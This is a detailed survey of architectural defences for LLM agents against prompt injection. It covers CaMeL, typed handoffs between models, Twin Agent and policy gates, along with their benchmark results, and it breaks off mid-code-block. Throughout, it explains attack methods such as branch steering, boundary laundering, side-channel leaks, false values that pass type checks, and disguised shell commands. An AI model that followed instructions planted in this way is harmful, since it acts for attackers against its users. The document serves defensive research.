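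The program can also contain conditions, such as paying an invoice today if it is overdue and scheduling the payment otherwise. An attacker can't add a third option but can make the invoice look overdue. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and doesn't count it as a failure of the design, since the user's request allowed both branches. Whether branch steering does harm depends on what the branches do.

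The separation can also protect privacy. The privileged model must be good at planning and writing code, but it receives only the user's request. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer can do it. The company that runs the large model then never receives the user's emails.

The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved". People have to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests tire users. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, even though an employee might paste in text from a phishing message. They also describe side channels, which leak information without passing any value through a forbidden call. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.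 Their proposed remedies include fewer checks on harmless actions, such as reading a calendar, and more on irreversible ones. These remain suggestions, because the only evidence they offer from their own work is a few internal tests.

### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but the reference they give for this number leads to an unrelated paper. Other teams that have run CaMeL report that it stops nearly all attacks but has much lower utility.

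*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo through an adapter. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody attacked it. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched on and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, in both roles. On average over the four settings, 0.4% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 37.0% of its tasks while under attack. Task completion ranged from 20.0% in the Slack setting to 49.2% in the office workspace. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 without a defence completed 75.3% of AgentDojo's tasks when nobody attacked it. The conditions differ, but CaMeL seems to have roughly halved this model's utility.

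*SecureClaw* and *Kairos* each present a rival defence, so their developers had little reason to tune CaMeL. Setup matters because CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for a tool's output without seeing it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt to its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL reached reasonable utility, and they say the original evaluation did so too. An outside run without good descriptions would make CaMeL look worse than it is.

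Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, compared five models with and without it. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised agents, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had set no policies, so the loss came from the separation itself rather than from blocked tool calls. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at planning, although the trend is uneven.

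They tested security on MultiAgentDojo, their own version of AgentDojo, which divides the tools among several agents. With 949 attack cases for each model, the attack success rates were:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

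For GPT-5.5, these results show a drawback to CaMeL and no benefit, so a firm that expected only attacks like these would have no reason to use it with that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against ruling out CaMeL on this basis, because in a large trial, attackers who adapted to their target succeeded at least some of the time against every frontier model tested.

The best evidence on attackers who adapt comes from Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*. Their program rewrites an injection for up to six rounds, and the only feedback it gets from the target is whether each attempt worked. They used it against ten defences on five models, most of them small and cheap. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped all of the stock attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall. Ma and colleagues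 explain that rewording an injection can't defeat it as long as its policies are correct, because it doesn't judge the wording at all. It also had the largest utility cost on four of the five models. (Some members of this team have a competing defence too.)

CaMeL also uses more tokens, and developers pay for models by the token. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. This was the largest increase of any defence in the comparison.

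### When one agent gives instructions to another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one could query a database, and one could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

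The first two agents behaved correctly, and their plans were the same with and without the attack. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a plan that included the extra email. Every successful attack on CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo worked this way, which the researchers call boundary laundering. Willison warned about this in 2023, when he advised developers to be very careful about feeding one model's output into another.

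The researchers fix this by splitting each request into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and opaque variables, which that model can refer to by name but not read. The interpreter refuses any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and variables keep their labels when they are sent. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, and the additional loss of utility on AssetOpsBench averaged 3.2 points. Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

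The office assistant would have this problem if the firm used a separate agent to make payments. If that agent received a message such as "pay the invoice below", followed by the text of the invoice, the one model that can move money would read the attacker's words.

### Other patterns and what they leave open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including the Dual LLM pattern and a "code-then-execute" pattern, with CaMeL as the example of the latter. All six aim to prevent untrusted text that a model has read from triggering a harmful action, but they differ in how much the text can still influence.

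| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | The arguments of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
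| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles outside text only through opaque variables | The contents of the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | The values in the program and the choice between its branches |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into an action | The action, but not the wording of the final reply |

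The context-minimisation pattern is for cases where the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount. The chatbot turns the message into a database query, then writes its answer without the message in its context.

Plan-then-execute is simpler than CaMeL because it needs no special interpreter. If a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to his boss, the agent commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can change all of the email's text.

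This gives more protection when the plan fixes the arguments as well as the tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The plan for the boss's email is safer because the user's request already contains the address.

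In the map-reduce pattern, a malicious document can affect only how that document is handled. For example, when an assistant has to find this month's invoices among hundreds of files, a separate model reads each file and outputs yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by sending a fake invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to combine patterns and to build agents for particular applications. They doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. This narrow focus makes their patterns easier to use than a general system, since the developer of an invoice assistant, for example, knows most of the steps in advance. But it also means the patterns don't help much with an agent meant to do anything the user asks.

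### Tasks that nobody can plan before reading

The main objection to separating planning from reading is that an agent often has to read something to find out what to do. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, give the example of an agent that fixes bugs in a public software project. The agent learns what is broken from bug reports, which anyone can write. Under the Dual LLM pattern, the privileged model receives only a placeholder, $REPORT, in place of the report's text. It can't find out which file has the bug or what goes wrong, so it can't plan a fix.

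The privileged model could leave the whole repair to the quarantined model and store the result as $PATCH. But then it would be adding code to the project without having read it, and whoever wrote a malicious report might in effect have written that code. CaMeL would label the patch as dependent on an outsider's text, but that doesn't help much, because every patch that fixes a reported bug would carry the same label. The amount on an invoice poses the same difficulty, except that here the untrusted value is software.

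Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about a programming agent that has to learn from other people's code and documentation. In their safest design, a quarantined model turns the outside material into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent has to work without explanations or examples. Jacob and colleagues have a quarantined model report only a few restricted facts, such as the file name, the line number and the type of bug. How safe this is depends on what an attacker can express in those facts.

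A developer can also try to have the model plan for everything the data might contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes one long program in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. On 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for such agents, input tokens rose from about 1.8 million with no defence to 2.95 million with CaMeL, and output tokens rose about 35-fold, from 13,000 to 456,000. The CaMeL runs allowed five tries at each task, which may account for part of the increase. But the planning model also produced about three times as much output as all the calls to the quarantined model combined, which the paper attributes to the length of the plans. Screens come in a limited number of familiar kinds, but nobody could write a branch for every bug that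 a stranger might report.

The more often people give agents such tasks, the more serious the objection is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant should very seldom have to choose or order its actions based on untrusted data. For instance, a request to tell regular collaborators about a holiday only needs a plan that loops over a list of names. Another of their examples fits this view less well. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, so the email determines which private information the assistant looks up, and a dishonest sender can ask for more than he should have.

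Ma and colleagues take a less optimistic view. They sort AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open:

- In a fully specified task, the request contains the action and all its details, such as a change to a given postal address.
- In a "param-open" task, the request contains the action but some details are in a document, as with paying the bill in a particular file.
- In an "action-open" task, the document determines the action, as with doing everything on a to-do list on a website.

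They say typical requests leave at least some details open. In their tests on GPT-4o-mini without any defence, the stock attack succeeded in 87.5% of the action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. Injections therefore work best on the tasks that are hardest to plan in advance.

An invoice assistant mostly gets param-open tasks, and separating planning from reading works well for these if someone writes sensible policies for the details. A bug-fixing agent mostly gets action-open tasks. Its developer can restrict what the planner learns from the data, or let the planner read the data and change its plan, with taint labels to record whose text has influenced it. Neither agent can simply ignore outside instructions. For example, an employee who tells her assistant to do everything on a shared to-do list lets everyone who can edit the list influence what the assistant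 does. An attacker's entry can look exactly like a colleague's, so the agent can tell them apart only if there is a record of who wrote each one.

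## What may the quarantined part tell the privileged part?

An agent that fixes bugs has to learn something from a stranger's bug report to know what to fix. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software. An agent that read the bug reports in full completed 61.2% of the tasks but obeyed instructions planted in the reports 97.0% of the time. When the model that edited the code learned nothing from the reports, no attack succeeded, but the model fixed no bugs.

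What the quarantined model may pass to the privileged one determines how an agent balances usefulness and safety. OpenSSH's monitor only has to check each request against a table, but a privileged model may treat text as an instruction, so the form of a message matters as well as its length.

The easiest compromise is for the quarantined model to pass on a summary. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing systems of several agents, includes a defence in which a quarantined model summarises every tool result and the privileged model reads the summary. The quarantined model is instructed to leave out anything that looks like a directive, but an attacker may already control that model, so it may not comply. In a different system, Hu and colleagues added an instruction to bug reports for the model reading them to copy the attacker's text word for word into its message, and the model did so every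 time.

### Numbers and choices from a list

Type-directed privilege separation lets the quarantined model answer only in forms that leave no room for free text. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, a revised version of the paper with the bug-fixing example, allow four types of data to cross:

- integers, such as a line number
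- floating-point numbers, which can have a fractional part, such as a price
- Booleans, which are yes or no
- a choice from a fixed list of phrases that the developer has checked in advance

The quarantined model can combine several of these, including short lists of them, in one message called a handoff. It can also put free text in an opaque variable, as in the Dual LLM pattern. Messages from the privileged model to the quarantined model have no restrictions.

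Conventional code enforces the format of the quarantined model's messages. Jacob and colleagues use structured outputs, a feature of most commercial models in which the provider's software ensures that an answer fits a given format. A hijacked quarantined model can't switch this feature off, but the provider's software becomes part of the trusted computing base. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that software can check the message again with a few lines of code.

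The format's fixed list must not contain text from outsiders. If a developer let the quarantined model choose among the subject lines in an inbox, an attacker could put an instruction in a subject line. The format also needs a way to report failure. Otherwise, a model that can't find the line number it has to return will make one up. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, tells its quarantined model to use an explicit failure value whenever the format has one.

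### Three agents with typed messages

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an ordinary and a separated version.

The shopping agent looks for a product that matches the user's request in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Anyone could post a review, so the quarantined model reads the reviews and turns each one into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged side receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the attack, one review of the right product ends with a fake alert saying that the product is a banned substance. (The privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, so this version wouldn't stop a dishonest seller who put an instruction in the description.)

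The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from the week's fixed one-hour slots. The privileged model compares these with the user's calendar, and a separate email-writing model drafts the reply. The attacker is the other person and asks for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions.

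The bug-fixing agent needs a longer message. Its quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code, and returns one of 52 categories of bug, one of three sizes of fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code. For each place it gives a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "probably contains the bug". Ordinary code replaces the file number with the file's name. A planning model that has never seen the report then writes three plans, and a quarantined judge that has seen the report picks one by returning its number. The privileged model fixes the bug using the message and the chosen plan. The attacker's text asks for an extra file in the project.

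| Agent and model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, separated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The tests covered 500 shopping requests, 100 pairs of simulated people and 180 bugs. The researchers used one fixed attack text per agent. This is a less serious weakness than it would be in a test of a filter, because no wording of the attack can reach the privileged model.

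Separation did not measurably reduce the performance of the shopping and calendar agents, which need little more than scores and times from the untrusted text. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of natural language in real bug reports. For example, a user might write that dates come out a day early for customers in Tokyo, but the handoff could convey only that lines 40 to 60 contain a calculation error. The researchers also tested the format extensively on 52 other bugs before settling on it. Developers would have to repeat that work for each new kind of agent, and Jacob and colleagues leave automating it to future research.

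### How much a typed message can carry

The capacity of a message, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages the sender could have chosen. A choice among eight options, such as the role of a place in the code, therefore carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. That is less than one character of ordinary text, which takes 8 bits in the usual encoding.

Capacity adds up over repeated messages, though. Three such choices carry 9 bits, enough for one character, and 267 carry 801 bits, enough for a sentence of 100 characters. A single integer can carry as much if nobody limits its size, because a 241-digit number can hold 800 bits. It would pass a check that only tests whether the value is an integer.

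A type check therefore also needs to limit how many values may cross and how large each may be. An integer from 0 to 10 carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits. Jacob and colleagues keep their review scores in this range, and they cap list lengths to prevent what they call decoding attacks. Their general list of types sets no maximum for integers, so a developer who follows it has to add one.

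Even sensible limits can leave a fair amount of room. Suppose the bug-fixing agent works on a project with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, and its handoff may list ten places:

```
one place  = 12 (file) + 3 (role) + 10 (first line) + 10 (last line)
           = 35 bits
ten places = 350 bits, or about 44 characters
```

An attacker could encode a short command in the line numbers. It would do harm only if the privileged model decoded the numbers and obeyed the result, and a task that uses them as line numbers doesn't call for decoding them. Jacob and colleagues say that an integer cannot contain an injected command. This claim depends on how models read integers, and the limits on the count and range of the numbers make it safer to rely on.

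The channels in other designs are also measured in bits. *ChannelGuard* (2026) describes a gate between agents that passes at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks data types by capacity. Booleans carry less than choices from a list, which carry less than free text. The paper suggests that a policy could let an untrusted yes or no affect an important action, because an outsider then has only one bit of influence. The damage one bit can do depends on the question. If the privileged model asks whether an invoice is genuine and pays when the answer is yes, an attacker who controls the answer can get a fake invoice paid.

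### False values of the right type

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) uses AgentDojo's bank setting as a case study. In one of the attacks in that setting, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. If the quarantined model can return only a supplier from the firm's list and an amount, its message has no field for the second payment. But this restriction doesn't stop a bill that lists 900 where it should list 90, because the quarantined model reads the bill correctly and 900 is a valid integer.

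In the terms of *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), the second payment would violate control-flow integrity, because the approved plan didn't contain it, and the false amount violates data-flow integrity. Type-directed separation stops the instruction but lets the false value through. Jacob and colleagues treat misinformation as out of scope, so their attack success rates of 0.0% exclude it.

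Taking medians gives the shopping agent some protection against false reviews. Suppose a product has 101 reviews, and the quarantined model scores each in a separate session, so that an injection in one review can't change the others' scores. The median is the 51st score when they are sorted. An attacker who controls 51 of the reviews can set the median by giving them all the same score, whatever the 50 honest reviewers wrote.

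With 50 false scores, the attacker can't quite do this. If all 50 are tens, the 51 honest scores take the first 51 places, and the median is the highest honest score. If all 50 are zeros, the median is the lowest honest score. The attacker can move the median anywhere between these two values, but not beyond them. With 20 false scores, the median stays between the 31st and the 51st of the 81 honest scores.

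How far that moves the result depends on how much the honest reviewers disagree. If 50 of them give a 3 and 50 give a 9, a single false review decides whether the median is 3 or 9. It would move an average by at most 0.1 (10 ÷ 101), so the median isn't always the safer choice on a short scale. Products with few reviews are also easy targets, since two false reviews out of three are enough to control the median. That is a good reason to tell the privileged model how many reviews there are.

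The attacker can do all of this just as well without an injection, by writing fake reviews that praise the product. Such reviews mislead human shoppers too.

The other two agents have their own versions of this problem. A dishonest bug report could describe a nonexistent fault in the login code, and the quarantined model, working as intended, could pass on the right file and line numbers. The privileged model would then look for something to change in working code. An attacker who also controls the judge can pick the worst of the three plans but can't add a fourth. With the calendar agent, someone who rejects every suggested time could gradually learn from the emails when the user is free. The researchers' test wouldn't count this as a leak because it checks only for a secret phrase from the event descriptions.

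The calendar agent may also expose the privileged model to untrusted text in a later task. It copies the other person's description of the meeting from an opaque variable into the user's calendar, which the privileged model reads when it arranges the next meeting. Unless the code hides that description or keeps it marked as untrusted, the privileged model would then read any instruction in it.

Researchers have tested false values most directly on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the plan uses a quarantined vision model to locate the cookie banner so that the agent can click on it. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The vision model returned the fake banner's coordinates, two ordinary numbers, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website.

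They then tried to catch the lie by checking each answer against a second source. Comparing it with the page's underlying code worked for static Google advertisements, which sit in a frame labelled "Advertisement", but failed for a more flexible kind whose frame the attacker could replace. A second model had trouble rejecting fake banners without also rejecting real ones. Another attack made small changes to the pixels of an advertisement and got past both checks, even with settings that favoured security and raised many false alarms.

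### Twin Agent

Typed messages work well when a developer can say in advance which facts matter. That is hard with bug reports, so Hu and colleagues allow short pieces of free text instead. Their design borrows an idea from video compression, in which the sender transmits only what the receiver can't already predict.

Twin Agent has two nearly identical agents. The explorer sees the untrusted material but can't take privileged actions. The safe agent can act but never sees the material. For a bug fix, each step goes like this:

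1. The explorer reads the bug report and the record of everything that the safe agent has done so far.
2. It works out which command it would run next, but nobody runs that command.
3. If the safe agent would need a fact from the report to choose the same command, the explorer writes a hint. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. Conventional code cuts off or blocks any hint that exceeds the length limit, and a detector (another model call) blocks hints that look like injections.
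5. The safe agent reads the hint, chooses a command and runs it. Both agents see the output.

The limit was 100 characters in two of the benchmarks and 200 in AgentDojo. The safe agent's prompt for bug fixing also describes hints as untrusted background information, not commands. Because the explorer has the safe agent's findings so far, it doesn't have to summarise the whole report, and a single fact is often enough.

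Hu and colleagues tested the design on SWE-bench Lite, AgentDojo, and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent, a newer platform for attacking agents. The attacks were fixed texts.

| Benchmark and model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, Twin Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, Twin Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
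| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

The utility figures are impressive for a separated agent. CaMeL scored 30.9% on AgentDojo with the same model, although Hu and colleagues cut its retries from ten to three, which they say lowered its score by about four points. The gain on AgentDojo is one task out of 97, which is weak evidence for their suggestion that a shorter context may help the agent. Despite this overall gain, utility in the Slack setting fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, or from 19 tasks to 14. The 3.3% on DecodingTrust-Agent is two successful attacks out of 60.

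The researchers also attacked their own bug-fixing agent using knowledge of how it works. They used a search program to write 20 short hints meant to get past the detector and make the safe agent delete a file or add a secret code to one. None worked when the researchers gave them directly to the safe agent and checked only its next command. They then planted the hints in bug reports, with the line telling the explorer to copy them word for word, and let the agent run to the end of the task. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 runs, and the safe agent eventually did what the attacker wanted in 11 (4.7%).

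Hu and colleagues reran those 11 cases five times each. No attack succeeded, and they conclude that the earlier failures of the defense were random. They may be right, but if the defense had a 4.7% chance of failing on every run, it would still hold for 55 runs in a row about 7% of the time. The reruns are therefore weak evidence that the true rate is lower. Even random failures help an attacker who can file as many bug reports as he likes.

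The example of a failure involves a false value, not an order. According to the hint, a file didn't load because a certain string was missing from the end. The safe agent inspected the file, found that nothing else in the project mentioned the string, searched for a rule that might require it, and carried out the attacker's goal anyway. A genuine hint could have had the same form, so a better detector might not have caught this one.

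Twin Agent costs about twice as much per bug as the ordinary agent, because two models work on every step. Longer hints helped the safe agent fix more bugs, but they also let more attacks succeed. The test of how hint length affects utility used only 20 bugs, so it can't show precisely which length is best.

### What each design assumes about the messages

Both designs allow for a compromised quarantined side. Type-directed separation assumes that the privileged model won't treat a number or a pre-approved phrase as a command. A developer can check most of this by reading the format, which stays the same when the firm changes models. Twin Agent assumes that no short text can both pass the detector and persuade the safe agent. Hu and colleagues base this assumption on their observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long injections, and say they can offer no formal guarantee.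 A firm that switched to a cheaper model would have to test the assumption again.

A hint of 100 printable characters carries at most about 657 bits, less than twice as much as the ten places in the bug-fixing handoff. More importantly, the safe agent understands a hint without decoding anything. The limit also applies to each hint separately, so an explorer that sends one at every step could send 3,000 characters in 30 steps. Hu and colleagues did not test attacks that build up over several turns because of the cost, so it is unclear how much such attacks matter. No outside team seems to have repeated the tests of either design.

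For the office assistant's invoices, typed messages are the better choice. The quarantined model could return a supplier from the firm's list and an amount below a set limit, and ordinary code could look up the account number. A 100-character hint could hold a thief's account number and a plausible reason for the change. The choice is harder for bug fixing, because typed messages reduced the number of successes by a third, while hints did not reduce it. A project whose maintainers read every change before accepting it might reasonably prefer hints.

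## Who should decide whether a proposed action is carried out?

The office assistant's quarantined model may report that the print shop charges 900 when the real price is 90, and the privileged model can't detect the error from the number alone. One option is to let the privileged model only propose the payment. A policy gate, which is conventional code outside the model, then allows or refuses the proposal. If the gate allows it, separate conventional code makes the payment.

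A hijacked model can still propose any action, but a proposal has no effect by itself. Similarly, an attacker who controls OpenSSH's child process has to ask the monitor to perform any privileged operation.

### One payment and four roles

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The idea comes from accounting, where the clerk who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it. Jing built the system for an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer, but the roles suit the office assistant too.

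Suppose the firm lets the assistant pay known suppliers up to 200 without asking anyone.

1. The planner, which is the privileged model, receives the employee's request, the supplier's name and the amount. It proposes to pay the print shop 90.
2. Ordinary code adds the account number from the firm's supplier list to make a complete payment order.
3. The policy gate checks the order against its rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". It allows this one and issues an approval for it.
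4. The executor checks that the approval matches the order and that nobody has used it before. It then marks the approval as used and sends the order to the bank.
5. The auditor later reads the log and reports anything that doesn't add up, such as a payment without an approval.

| Role | What it can read | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | The employee's request, the supplier's name, the amount | Propose a payment |
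| Policy gate | The complete order, the supplier list, the rules | Allow, deny or ask the employee |
| Executor | The order, its approval, the bank credential | Send an approved order once |
| Auditor | The log and the bank statement | Report problems |

If the false amount of 900 reaches the planner, the gate refers the payment to the employee, but if the attacker claims only 190, the assistant pays it. A gate limits the loss to what its rules allow, so it matters a great deal where those rules come from.

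The auditor can't stop a payment, and it needs a complete log. When several programs wrote to Jing's log at once, some records disappeared without warning. With two programs writing, 9.66% of the records were lost, and with eight, 31.32% were lost. Making the programs take turns fixed this, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

### Why a request should not be shell text

Many agents act by writing a line of text for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. These commands are hard for the gate to check because the same action can be written in many ways. A command to delete a file can give the file's full path, a shortened name, or a variable that contains the path. It can also start Python and have Python delete the file. Jing's test includes fifteen families of such disguises.

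An allowed program may be able to start a forbidden one. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `find`, a common tool for locating files, which can run other programs with the `-exec` option.

With a structured request, the planner fills in a form instead:

```
operation:  pay_invoice
supplier:   print-shop
amount:     90.00
invoice:    2026-114
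```

The operation has to come from a fixed list and every field has a type, so the gate can check the values without working out what a shell command would do. A file path may still pass through a link into a different folder, so the gate needs to determine where the path leads. A request to run a script can also be well formed even if the script itself does serious harm.

In Jing's test, a gate that read command text let through 43.6% of the disguised attacks, while a version that accepted only structured requests let through 22.2% (4 of 18). Few of the test's attacks used the structured format, so the second figure is weak evidence of how much the format helps.

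### What an approval has to cover

Suppose the gate approves a request to pay every order in a file, and the hijacked assistant changes the file before the executor opens it. The request hasn't changed, so the approval still looks valid. Jing's first version had this flaw, and in a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file.

The solution is to tie the approval to the exact bytes the executor will use. The gate computes a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and stores it with the approval. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The executor computes the hash again just before it runs the file and stops if the two don't match. This raised the number of blocked attacks on approvals from 19 to 28 out of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%), and none of the seven swaps ran.

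An approval should also work only once. Otherwise a hijacked assistant could keep the approval to pay the print shop 90 and use it to pay the same invoice every day. Jing's system at one stage allowed this kind of reuse and blocked only 77.8% of the attempts in that test. After the fix, it blocked 100%. The executor now records that it has used an approval. If a separate program did this and crashed before making the record, the approval would stay valid.

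Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them. The attacks also exposed a bug that made the system look safer than it was. Two kinds of request always caused an error, which the gate treated as a denial.

### How well the four roles worked

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attacks on approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system on one computer. The main result covers the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

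| Variant | Attacks that succeeded | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that reads command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and the file check | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same inside a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox, which limits the folders that a command can change, accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. A firm that copied the four roles without the sandbox should therefore not expect the lower figure. The file check made no difference here because it protects against swaps, which these attacks don't use.

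The 7.7% is also partly a prediction. Jing used a simplified model of the sandbox to predict which attacks the sandbox would block, then ran 94 of the attacks against the real one. Five of the 66 attacks that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The similarity between the percentages is mostly a coincidence, because the model had predicted that five different attacks of the 94 would take effect. The model and the real run agreed only on attacks that did nothing, so the model is a poor guide to which attacks will work.

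Three of the five real successes deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and files left over from the agent made a fourth unclear. The fifth was a real escape, because the sandbox blocked deletions outside the workspace only on the workspace's disk volume. The agent could delete a file on another volume without any warning.

The sandbox also wrongly blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). The initial count was 11, but five of those tasks only read files, which the real sandbox allows. The gate had approved all six blocked tasks, but they failed because its rules allowed changes in folders where the sandbox didn't.

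In a less prominent but more worrying result, the full system wrongly allowed 23.0% of another group, which appears to be 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations. Jing counts "ask" as permission because a hijacked agent might approve its own requests, so some of the 17 may be cases where "ask" was a sensible response. Jing is an independent researcher, and someone else still needs to check these results.

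### Keeping the model in its own process

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) separates the model's reasoning from its actions more strictly. The agent runs in a separate process that can't open files, start programs or call tools. It can reach only the engine, a second process that contains the gate and all the tools, and the service that runs the model. Each time the system starts, the agent's process tries several forbidden actions, such as writing a file. If any of them works, the sandbox has a fault and the system won't run.

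The gate has four levels, and most actions never reach the last two:

- Fixed rules allow or deny actions by type and target.
- A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier look for signs of an attack.
- A separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the tests, judges unclear cases.
- A person decides whatever is left.

Parallax's engine also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, so that mistakes can be undone. This would have helped in a case like the PocketOS deletion if the copy had included the database, but it can't reverse a payment or unsend an email.

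Fokou, also an independent researcher, tested the gate by sending 280 harmful actions straight to it, as if an attacker already controlled the model. With the default settings, it blocked 277 of them (98.9%) and none of 50 legitimate actions, though a sample that small is compatible with a true false-denial rate of up to about 5.8%. The strictest settings blocked every attack but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Before the final run, Fokou had closed gaps in the rules found in earlier tests, so the default result probably overstates the gate's effectiveness.

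Three recent models refused to propose any of the harmful actions even without a gate, so the gate made no measurable difference for those models and attacks. It is still useful in case somebody finds an attack that works or the owner switches to a weaker model. One small model that Fokou tried briefly did comply with harmful requests.

The engine is a lot of code to trust, since it contains the tools, the agent's memory and a web server as well as the gate. OpenSSH's monitor has a much narrower scope. The gate also doesn't check what scripts contain, so a hijacked agent could write a harmful script in one action and run it in the next, and each request might look harmless. Jing's hash check wouldn't prevent this, because it shows only that a script is the one the gate approved.

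### Signing the steps in advance

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person authorises the steps of a job before the agent starts. Each step names a tool, fixes some of its arguments and limits the others, for example to a list of approved accounts. The person signs the full set of steps with a private key that the agent never has.

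One signature is enough because each block contains the hash of the next one. For a job with two steps, the employee's software builds the list from the end:

```
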